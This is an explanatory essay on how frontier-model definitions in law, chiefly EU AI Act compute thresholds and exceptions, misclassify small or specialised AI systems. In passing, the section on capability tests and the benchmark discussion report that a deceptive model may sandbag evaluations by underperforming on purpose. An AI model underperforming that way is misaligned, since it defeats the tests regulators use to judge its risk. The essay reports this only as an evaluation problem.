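# When legal definitions of frontier AI models misjudge small or specialised systems

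## What a frontier-model definition does and the two ways it can fail

A frontier AI model is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Since 2023 governments have been writing rules for such models, and much of this work concerns catastrophic risk from models that help an amateur make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, or evade human control. The rules typically require developers to notify a regulator, test for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or protect the model from theft. These duties would be pointless for a spam filter, so each law needs a clause that specifies which models it covers. That clause is the law's definition of a frontier model, even if the law uses another term ("dual-use foundation model", "covered model", "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk").

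The definition has to be clear as well as sensible. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without some way of telling what belongs in it. If the category is vague, cautious firms spend money complying with rules that don't apply to them, and others break the law without knowing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, treats the boundary as a matter of proportion, with heavier duties for greater risks. Such lines are common in other fields. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra supervision, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping rules. But most risks rise gradually, so any line is partly arbitrary.

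A frontier-model definition can fail in two ways. It is over-inclusive if it covers a system that does not pose the risk lawmakers had in mind, and under-inclusive if it leaves out a system that does.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a clear example of a numerical criterion that includes too much. A model trained to transcribe speech using 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) meets the Commission's numerical criterion for a general-purpose model, which starts at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language. But the rules concern models that can perform many different tasks, and the Commission accepts that a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside them.

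Under-inclusion would occur if a company trained a protein-design tool, also with 10²⁴ FLOP, that turned out to be good at making toxins more lethal. A law that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover it. The scale is realistic, since *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation that general-purpose models do. Because the transcriber and the protein-design tool used the same amount, no single compute threshold can exclude the first and cover the second.

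Regulators and courts have ruled on very few such mistakes in AI, so most examples are regulators' illustrations or hypotheticals. A documented example from an older technology is the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "supercomputer" by the number of operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to spare the country's computer industry. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the unit of measurement eventually went out of date and that the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

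Raising a threshold reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, and lowering it does the reverse. Drafters can also join two tests, using "or" to guard against under-inclusion or "and" to guard against over-inclusion, but neither guards against both. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used each approach at different stages. A draft from May of that year covered models above a compute figure *or* with comparable performance, so that it would not miss efficient newcomers. The final text covered models above the figure *and* above a $100 million training cost, so that cheap models would drop out as computing got cheaper.

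### Four tests and when they give an answer

Laws use four kinds of test, alone or in combination, to decide which models count as frontier models. The tests differ as much in how early anyone can apply them as in what they measure.

| Test | Evidence | Earliest reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planned model size and data, or chips and hours used | Before training |
| Capability | Results of tests on the model itself | After training, before release |
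| Use | The task or decision the model serves; sometimes its number of users | Usually at release or later |
| Developer | Revenue, research spending, headcount | Before training |

A law can usefully require only what developers can still do once they know it applies to them. A rule about how to select training data is useless if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* discusses this problem under the name "determination time". The report also considers whether outsiders can check if a developer is covered. It cites an earlier AI law in New York, under which firms decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and compliance was correspondingly low.

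Capability is the criterion closest to the risks people worry about, but it is also the hardest to test. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because a different prompt or a little extra training may bring the ability out. Heim and Koessler add that companies can choose flattering tests, and that a developer can deliberately make a model underperform, or a deceptive model can do so itself ("sandbagging").

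Use-based categories suit harms that depend on where a model is used, such as bias in hiring, where model size hardly matters. They suit catastrophic misuse less well, because a general-purpose model has no single use, and a developer who publishes a model for download may never learn what people do with it. Tests based on the developer are easy to apply but can cover the wrong firms. A headcount test could miss a small developer of a very influential model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, yet cover a large manufacturer that is only trying AI out.

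### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the number performed per second. For language models, a developer can make a rough estimate of it with a simple calculation.

Two quantities go in. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, a short word or part of a longer one, that the model reads in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations on the way forward through the model, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

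*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Three cases show the range that matters for the law:

- A model with 1 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³ FLOP.
- A model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP.

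The last case specifies "active" parameters because many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters on any given token, and the formula counts only those. The first model is right at Europe's figure for general-purpose models, and the third is at the figure in the 2023 American executive order. The second, a substantial language model, falls short of the American figure by a factor of 37.

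Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model can use more compute than a larger one. The European Commission's examples include two real but unnamed models. One had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other had only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds the threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

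A second way to calculate the same figure is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, at an assumed 50% utilisation. That gives 7.2 × 10⁸ seconds × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 10²³ FLOP. This method requires no knowledge of the model's design, so the company renting out the chips could in principle use it too.

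Neither route gives an exact figure. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer who reports 1.02 × 10²³ FLOP might have used from about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²³. The developer's best judgement therefore decides whether a model near the threshold falls under the definition.

A larger disagreement is over which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a mass of data, because the research linking compute to performance is based on it and because later adjustments usually added around 1% to the total. The EU's law counts all computation used to improve the model before release. Heim and Koessler's argument is weaker now that other uses of computation matter more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, has become relatively more important,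 as has the computation a model uses while answering. It gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that has failed.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Many laws start with compute, and Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of that choice, mostly on practical grounds. Compute is easy to calculate. A developer knows the figure roughly before training begins, because it has to budget for tens of thousands of chips, so it can have precautions such as protection against theft in place from the first day. The threshold is also hard to evade, because with given methods, training with less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a model's score on a particular test without reducing its ability.

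Training compute also reflects how much a developer spends. On their deliberately optimistic assumption of $1.80 an hour for a leading chip in 2024, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A high threshold therefore excludes university groups and most start-ups without needing a specific exemption for them.

They also acknowledge that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Compute predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting data), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each of these predictions is imprecise. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and some abilities appear abruptly. Risk also depends on much besides the model, including how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes with attacks and failures.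 The relationship between compute and risk changes over time, as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute and cheaper chips let more developers cross any given threshold. If AI moves away from the methods these correlations depend on, compute could stop predicting risk altogether.

They conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions, which it may drop if the tests find no cause for concern. They compare this approach to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then studies the ecological risk in depth.

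This is now close to a consensus. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that compute should not be used alone and is best used, if at all, as an easy first screen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reaches the same view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It warns that a compute threshold may make both errors, missing small models with harmful abilities and overloading evaluators with large harmless ones.

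However, some of the supporting claims look weaker than they did in 2024. Outsiders *could* verify compute, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it compares, including those of the EU and the US, still rely on figures reported by developers themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute as a pre-screen at the training stage but observes that existing thresholds don't count the computation a model uses when answering, which can raise its ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years.

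Calling compute "only a filter" is a good answer to worries about over-inclusion but does little to address under-inclusion. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the second stage can exempt it after some paperwork and testing. A dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, so the law needs another way to cover it.

### A moving frontier or a fixed level of risk

All this assumes that lawmakers know which models they want to cover, but the word "frontier" doesn't settle that. In their summary of workshops on the subject held by two Washington think tanks, CSET and CNAS, Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings. In the first, a frontier model is one at or beyond the current cutting edge. This category moves as the field advances, and it can be narrow (only models with unprecedented abilities or scale) or broader (some models slightly behind as well). In the second,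 a frontier model is any model above a certain level of risk, however old or common it has become.

Most definitions are of the first kind. The Frontier Model Forum, as quoted in *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies signed commitments about general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. There is still no agreed wording. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, risk and compute, and notes that some people dismiss the term as hype.

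The choice between a fixed threshold and one that moves with the field greatly affects how many models a definition covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028 if spending on compute keeps growing. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models each year over that period. Not all of these models would carry legal obligations, since some will never reach the market in question, but the difference still matters to a regulator with a fixed number of staff.

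A definition that moves with the frontier keeps the number of covered models manageable by dropping older ones, even if they are still dangerous. For example, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen might be at the frontier in its first year, so the law would apply to it. Three years later, dozens of models might be able to do the same, but the law would cover none of them because they would no longer be at the frontier. Unless defences had improved, the danger would have grown. A definition based on a fixed level of risk would still cover all these models, but the list would keep getting longer, and applying the definition would require measuring risk, which nobody yet does well.

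A fixed compute threshold resembles the second kind of definition but doesn't quite fit it. Over time, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of compute, so the level of risk at the threshold rises.

Toner and Fist think the moving definition is more workable, because the main justification for special rules is ignorance about what the newest models can do. American chemicals law is similar in that a manufacturer needs permission for any substance not on the government's list of known substances. *Legal Considerations* suggests that a law could treat models the same way and exempt them from the special rules once regulators understand them.

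Narrow models fit badly into either scheme, and Toner and Fist leave open how to handle them. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and could pose serious risks in a more advanced form. A test of general ability would not reveal those risks. Such a program cannot write an essay or fix a bug, so it would rank below a mediocre chatbot however dangerous it became. One possible remedy is a separate compute threshold for each field. Heim and Koessler would first want to know whether more compute reliably makes models in that field more dangerous, and how many laboratories the threshold would cover. For biology, they were unsure whether more compute reliably increases the danger, and they feared that a threshold would cover too many laboratories.

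## Europe's test for general-purpose models: transcription, chess and weather

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies models in two steps. The first is to decide whether a model is a general-purpose AI model. The second is to decide whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties and which the Act presumes if the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. A model that isn't general-purpose never reaches the second step, however much computation was used, so the Act's treatment of specialised systems depends mostly on the first.

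The duties at the first step are mainly paperwork. According to the European Commission, developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of these duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary. These duties are aimed less at catastrophe than at copyrighted training data and businesses that build on a model without knowing its limits. If a harmless model is wrongly included, its developer has to produce some documents. Wrongly excluding a dangerous model is a more serious error, because the model then also avoids the second step.

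### From a definition to a number

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different products. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, but excludes models still in research or prototyping. It doesn't quantify its main terms, such as how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must do them to be competent. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) is more specific. It treats models with at least a billion parameters and "a large amount of data" as general, though it gives no figure for the data.

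The European Commission decided that no one could list every task a general-purpose model must perform, so its July 2025 guidelines set an "indicative criterion" with two parts. The training compute must exceed 10²³ FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from a text description. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality but the most suitable one for now, because it reflects both quantities in the recital, the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

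This is a low threshold. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²³ FLOP costs about $70,000, which a small company or a well-funded university group could afford. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had found at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the models in this second group, more than a third of the total, exceeded the threshold.

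The threshold was lower in a draft that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published for comment in April 2025. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed 10²² FLOP, based on four unnamed models with between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 3 × 10²¹ to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of 40, and the proposed threshold fell near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

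The Commission raised the figure because it judged several of the draft's reference models unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Academic groups or non-profits had trained them purely for research. The final list has eight models, only one of which falls clearly below 10²³.

That reason concerns who trains such models, not what the models can do. One model in the draft had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens of text, which takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That was above the draft threshold but is only a fifth of the final one. If a company trained and sold an identical model, the criterion would now indicate that it is not general-purpose, even though it has the billion parameters that the recital mentions and 3 trillion tokens is not a small amount of data.

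The figures in the reference list are also less certain than they look. The estimate of about 10²³ FLOP for the image generator assumes that its chips ran at 50% of their peak speed. The draft assumed 56%, which gave 1.2 × 10²³, and at 46% the model would fall below the threshold. The highest figure on the list, 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a language model with 1 billion parameters, also comes from chip-hours and an assumed speed of 50% of peak. If that figure were right, the usual formula implies that the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model listed. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the chips ran well below half their peak speed for much of the time.

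The Commission justifies its 10²³ threshold as the compute typically used to train a billion-parameter model on plenty of data. If developers keep training small models on more data, the typical figure will rise, and by this logic the threshold should rise with it. But improving algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market change, but hasn't committed to raising or lowering the threshold.

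### Why the type of output matters

A test based on compute alone would cover any large model, including one that forecasts rain. The second part of the criterion is meant to prevent this. The Commission says that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It admits that the case for images and video is weaker, but includes them because a model that can generate whatever a user describes is flexible enough to serve many purposes.

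"Text" includes computer code, and "audio" includes speech. The April draft covered only text and images, so a model trained on speech alone could qualify only through an exception, if benchmarks showed that it matched text models in range and performance. Under the final version, such a model meets the criterion directly.

The Commission then gives examples of models, nearly all trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. None refers to a named product.

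| What the model does (10²⁴ FLOP) | Does it meet the criterion? | Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Likely general-purpose |
| Transcribes speech | Yes: produces text | Outside, if that is all it does well |
| Reads text aloud | Yes: produces speech | Outside, on the same condition |
| Sharpens low-resolution images | Yes, according to the Commission | Outside, on the same condition |
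| Fills in damaged parts of images | Yes, according to the Commission | Outside, on the same condition |
| Composes music from prompts and lyrics | Yes: sung lyrics count as speech | Outside, on the same condition |
| Makes sound effects | Yes: produces some poor speech | Outside, on the same condition |
| Plays chess or video games | No | Outside |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | Outside |

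Chess and weather models fail the criterion because they produce none of the listed outputs, and their narrow range of tasks supports the same result. The transcriber and the models next to it in the table meet the criterion, so they are excluded only if an exception applies. Under that exception, a model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks generality or can't do a wide range of tasks competently.

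The outcome is surely right for chess, weather and transcription, but a model must still meet the exception's condition. Given a recorded question, a model that only transcribes will write the question down. A model that can also translate a recording, summarise it and answer questions about it would be much harder to classify as narrow, even if its developer sold it only for taking minutes.

Some of the other examples are harder to defend. A program that sharpens images doesn't generate them from text, so on a literal reading it should fail the output test, as the chess program does. The Commission nevertheless treats it as meeting the criterion because it can generate images, probably a holdover from the April draft, in which any image output was enough. The sharpening program falls outside the definition either way, but its developer apparently has to show that it is narrow, which the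 developer of a chess program does not.

The Commission's distinction between image and music generators is also slight. It regards text-to-image models as potentially general because they can produce a wide range of visual outputs, but it counts "generating music" as a narrow set of tasks. Music generators also produce a wide range of outputs, and the recital on generative models mentions audio alongside text, images and video. Music generators are trained on recordings, many of which are presumably under copyright, but if a model falls outside the class, the Act doesn't require its developer to have a copyright policy or publish a summary of its training content. Ordinary copyright law still applies, but judged by the Act's copyright aim alone, this looks like under-inclusion.

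Other parts of the Act can still apply to a system whose model is not general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, describes separate rules requiring providers of systems that produce synthetic speech, images or text to mark the output as artificial. Those rules apply to a speech synthesiser whether or not its model is general-purpose.

#### The missing example of a code model

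In a draft, the AI Office described a model trained only on code, using 10²³ FLOP, and suggested that it could fall outside the general-purpose class because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final text omits this example and makes clear in a footnote that code is text. A code-only model above the threshold therefore meets the criterion, and its developer has no official example to support an exception.

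The Commission was probably wise to drop coding from its list of narrow tasks. Programming is a way of doing many other things, such as analysing data or operating other software, so a strong coding model probably isn't narrow in the way a transcriber is. A model that is very good at code may also be very good at finding and exploiting flaws in it. If coding had stayed on the list, the developer of such a model could have argued that it wasn't general-purpose, and so couldn't be a systemic-risk model, even if it could attack a power company's network.

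The same structure excludes specialised systems with other outputs. A biological AI tool that predicts molecular structures would presumably be excluded for the same reason as a weather model, however dangerous its predictions were.

### General models below the line

A model that does not meet the criterion can also, exceptionally, count as general-purpose if it shows significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks competently. In principle, this prevents the test from wrongly excluding general-purpose models.

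None of the Commission's ten examples illustrates the reverse exception. The closest is a language model trained with only 10²² FLOP. The Commission places it outside the class on the stated assumption that it can't perform a wide range of tasks, so low compute alone was evidently not enough to exclude it.

Two kinds of system could plausibly qualify this way. One is a large model with an unlisted kind of output, such as a robot controller that can cook, clean and repair machinery but produces movements instead of language. The other is an unusually good small language model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters crosses 10²³ FLOP only after training on about 11 trillion tokens, so a developer with less but better data could stay below that threshold.

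The Commission's counting rules make the second case more likely. For the 10²³ threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly update the model's own parameters. So if a company uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the computation used to write it doesn't count towards the small model's total. The count for the systemic-risk threshold is broader and can include generating training data.

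It is unclear who would notice such a model. Its developer has little reason to look for generality that would bring new duties, and the Commission doesn't routinely hear about models below the threshold. A complaint might bring one to its attention, since the Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model the right to report its developer for breaking the rules. A company that had integrated a capable small model and couldn't get documentation for it would have a motive to complain.

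The draft guidelines presumed that a text or image model below the threshold was not general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary. The final guidelines keep the same threshold but drop this presumption, so a developer whose model falls below it has somewhat less protection if the Commission later decides that the model is general-purpose.

### Who carries the doubt

The wording also changed for models above the threshold, from a "rebuttable presumption" in the draft to an "indicative criterion" in the final text. Lawyers doubt that much has changed. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, still reads the two parts of the criterion as a rebuttable presumption. Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, also uses the language of presumption, expecting fewer models to "presumptively qualify" now that the threshold is higher.

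A presumption usually comes with rules about who must prove what, but the guidelines set these rules only for the systemic-risk class. There, the developer bears the burden of proof and submits arguments, which the Commission accepts or rejects with reasons. The guidelines set out no comparable procedure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so the developer decides for itself, and the Commission may later decide otherwise.

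A hypothetical firm with a dozen employees plans to train a transcription model with 10²⁴ FLOP, at a chip cost of roughly $700,000. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act expects developers to estimate before a large training run whether the model will be general-purpose. The firm calculates its compute to within 30% and records its method and assumptions. Since the model will produce text, it meets the criterion, and the firm must argue that the exception applies.

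The final guidelines don't specify what evidence would be enough. Their examples assume that the model can do only one thing well, which is what the firm has to establish. The draft was a little more helpful, suggesting that the kind of training data could be grounds for rebuttal. A sensible file would describe the training data, show what the model does when asked for something other than a transcript, and explain why customers can't repurpose it. This would perhaps take a few days for a transcriber, but for a code model or the sound-effects model, which can talk a little, it could mean a long argument with no agreed standard for settling it.

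If the firm wrongly relies on the exception, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. The help desk says small companies receive special consideration when authorities set penalties, and a regulator is unlikely to seek the maximum from a firm that followed a published example. Still, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A cautious firm may decide that writing the documentation is cheaper than defending the exception, which would be over-inclusion in practice even though the law as written excludes the model.

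The main complaint in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, is that "significant generality" is still undefined, so companies must examine their models' abilities closely whatever the compute figure. The post concedes that the vagueness is probably deliberate, to leave room for a fast-moving technology. That seems right, since a precise list of tasks would have dated quickly. But the burden falls on the developers least able to afford legal advice, and the Commission could reduce it with little effort by publishing what evidence it would accept that a model is narrow.

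There appears to be no published decision so far on whether a particular model is general-purpose. The Commission's powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and issue fines took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has worked mainly through technical conversations with companies and means to keep its formal powers for cases where these fail. If borderline models come up in such conversations, other developers won't necessarily learn the outcome.

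The European Commission does not seem to have revised the criterion. In May 2026, the official download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version. The EU amended the AI Act in summer 2026, but Mayer Brown's account of the amendments includes no change to Article 3(63) and gives 10²³ FLOP as the current figure.

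### Specialised models built on general ones

Many specialised products, which might include a law firm's drafting assistant, start from someone else's general-purpose model, adapted with further training. Under a separate Commission test, the company that adapts the model takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The indicator of a significant change is that the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute, or more than about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁴. Few adaptations come near this, so most small companies that specialise a general model don't take on these duties, and the original developer remains responsible for the original model.

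A company may not know how much compute went into the original model and may be unable to estimate it. Unless the original is a systemic-risk model, the company must then compare its own training compute with a third of 10²³ instead, or about 3.3 × 10²². In the example just given, this would make the limit ten times stricter, so a company would be more likely to be covered because it lacked information. The original developer has the missing figure but may prefer to keep it secret.

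### Could a benchmark replace the threshold?

In its draft, the AI Office considered measuring generality directly with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but found them "too immature" for reliable classification. It also wanted a criterion that many small developers could check easily. According to a footnote in the final guidelines, the Commission may take benchmarks into account in future.

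*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It is an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and doesn't represent the Commission's position. The framework first excludes any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. It then tests the rest in four areas: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and reasoning with logic and numbers. The questions come from a collection of more than 16,000, each rated for how much it demands of each ability. A model's score for an ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. Finally, the evaluator either averages the scores and compares the result with a cutoff, or counts how many areas the model passes.

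The first step is the most attractive part. A developer could check it in an afternoon, and it would exclude the chess program, the weather model, the transcriber and the image sharpener without anyone having to calculate compute or decide whether song lyrics are speech.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Burden and colleagues fix no cutoff, but they describe a score of 4.0 as matching most people's intuitions and say OpenAI's GPT-4o qualifies at that level. In their own table of averages, GPT-4o scores 3.90 and would narrowly miss. A far smaller model with 14 billion parameters, which learned from the outputs of a larger one, scores 4.13 and would qualify. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scores 2.30 and would fail at any cutoff the study considers, though hardly anyone would call it a specialised tool. It fails because it isn't good enough at its many tasks, but a narrow model could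 also have a low average, so the score can't be used to tell the two apart. The definition requires competence as well as range, so excluding weak generalists is defensible, but it would make the class much smaller than the one the Commission drew.

The same table supports the worry about small models. One with 1.5 billion parameters scores 2.85, well above GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a model of that size can be trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

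Benchmarks also have practical problems. The study proposes to anchor its difficulty levels to human performance, but directly confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would take about 100,000 participants, so the upper levels would have to be extrapolated. Developers with models near the cutoff could deliberately make them underperform, which the study proposes to counter with controlled testing. The cutoff would also need periodic recalibration.

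Timing is the harder obstacle, because developers are supposed to know before a large training run whether the rules will apply, and a benchmark can only test a finished model. It would be more useful for the exceptions, when there is a dispute about what a finished model can do. The transcription firm could then submit a test result instead of an argument, and the Commission could use one to show that a model below 10²³ FLOP is general.

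## Europe's systemic-risk class: a presumption that can be rebutted or extended

If a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the AI Act gives its developer duties much heavier than paperwork. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as a misuser would, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. The European Commission makes no exception for open-source models. The risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

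The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the official text as of 27 July 2026, sets two alternative conditions for placing a model in the systemic-risk class. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission decides the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to meet the first condition.

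The presumption relies on a fixed compute threshold, although the European Commission's guidelines say that "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of ability and that the Commission expects the standard to rise. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the frontier when legislators chose that figure in 2023, but is well behind it now. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one, and that summer's amendments to the Act did not change the threshold.

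Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when that is. In early 2025 it said that it could change the existing threshold or add others. Until it does, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold but is no longer near the frontier has to argue that the model should not be classed as a systemic risk.

### From notification to decision

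The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers have to estimate the total training compute before starting a large run, the notice may be due before training begins. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

The total includes more than the training run itself. If a developer generates 100 samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly available. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. Further training by the developer after release counts, because the Commission treats it as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore enter the class a year later through updates.

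With the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. One way is to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It also strongly advises including details of the design, the training data and the tools the model will use. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

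The other way to rebut the presumption is to concede the model's capabilities but deny the risk, and it is hard to see who could succeed. The Commission won't accept safeguards, existing or planned, as a reason. In its view, a model that refuses questions about pathogens still poses the risk, and the refusals are part of managing it. This seems right, because filters fail and anyone who steals the model can remove them. Also, if a good filter took a model out of the class, its developer would no longer have a duty under these rules to maintain the filter.

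The remaining arguments concern the model itself. Suppose a company trains a video generator with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It meets the Commission's general-purpose criterion, because it makes video from text, and it exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, yet it can't write code or explain a laboratory procedure. The company would argue that it is far less capable than the most advanced models. But if the Commission compared it only with other video generators, it might be the most advanced of all. The guidelines don't specify which comparison applies. The model could also still do harm, since manipulation is on the Commission's list of risks. A large video generator is probably the most realistic example of a specialised system that could end up in the class by mistake.

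#### What happens while the developer waits

Submitting arguments does not suspend the duties. If the European Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for the class. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it tells the developer. The Commission's *Article 52* page, which sets out the procedure, contains no deadline for the decision.

How much this burdens a developer depends mostly on timing. If a developer plans to use 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 70 days at a steady rate, its model will cross the threshold on day 50. If the developer notifies the Commission before the run and the Commission agrees by day 50, the heavier duties never begin. If the Commission takes until six months after the start of the run to agree, the developer has to comply for more than four months, quite possibly including the model's release, even though it was right.

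Before the Commission rejects a rebuttal, the developer can see a draft of the decision, consult the file and respond. After an acceptance, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it are going to change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

### Adding a model from below the threshold

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the legislators regarded compute as only one of several approximations of what a model can do. To complement the compute threshold, they let the Commission designate individual general-purpose models that fall below it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

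Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria the Commission must consider. Three concern scale: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used, which the Commission may also infer from cost, time or energy. The fourth is the model's types of input and output, such as "biological sequences". The fifth is test results, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The last two are the model's effect on the EU market and its number of registered end-users.

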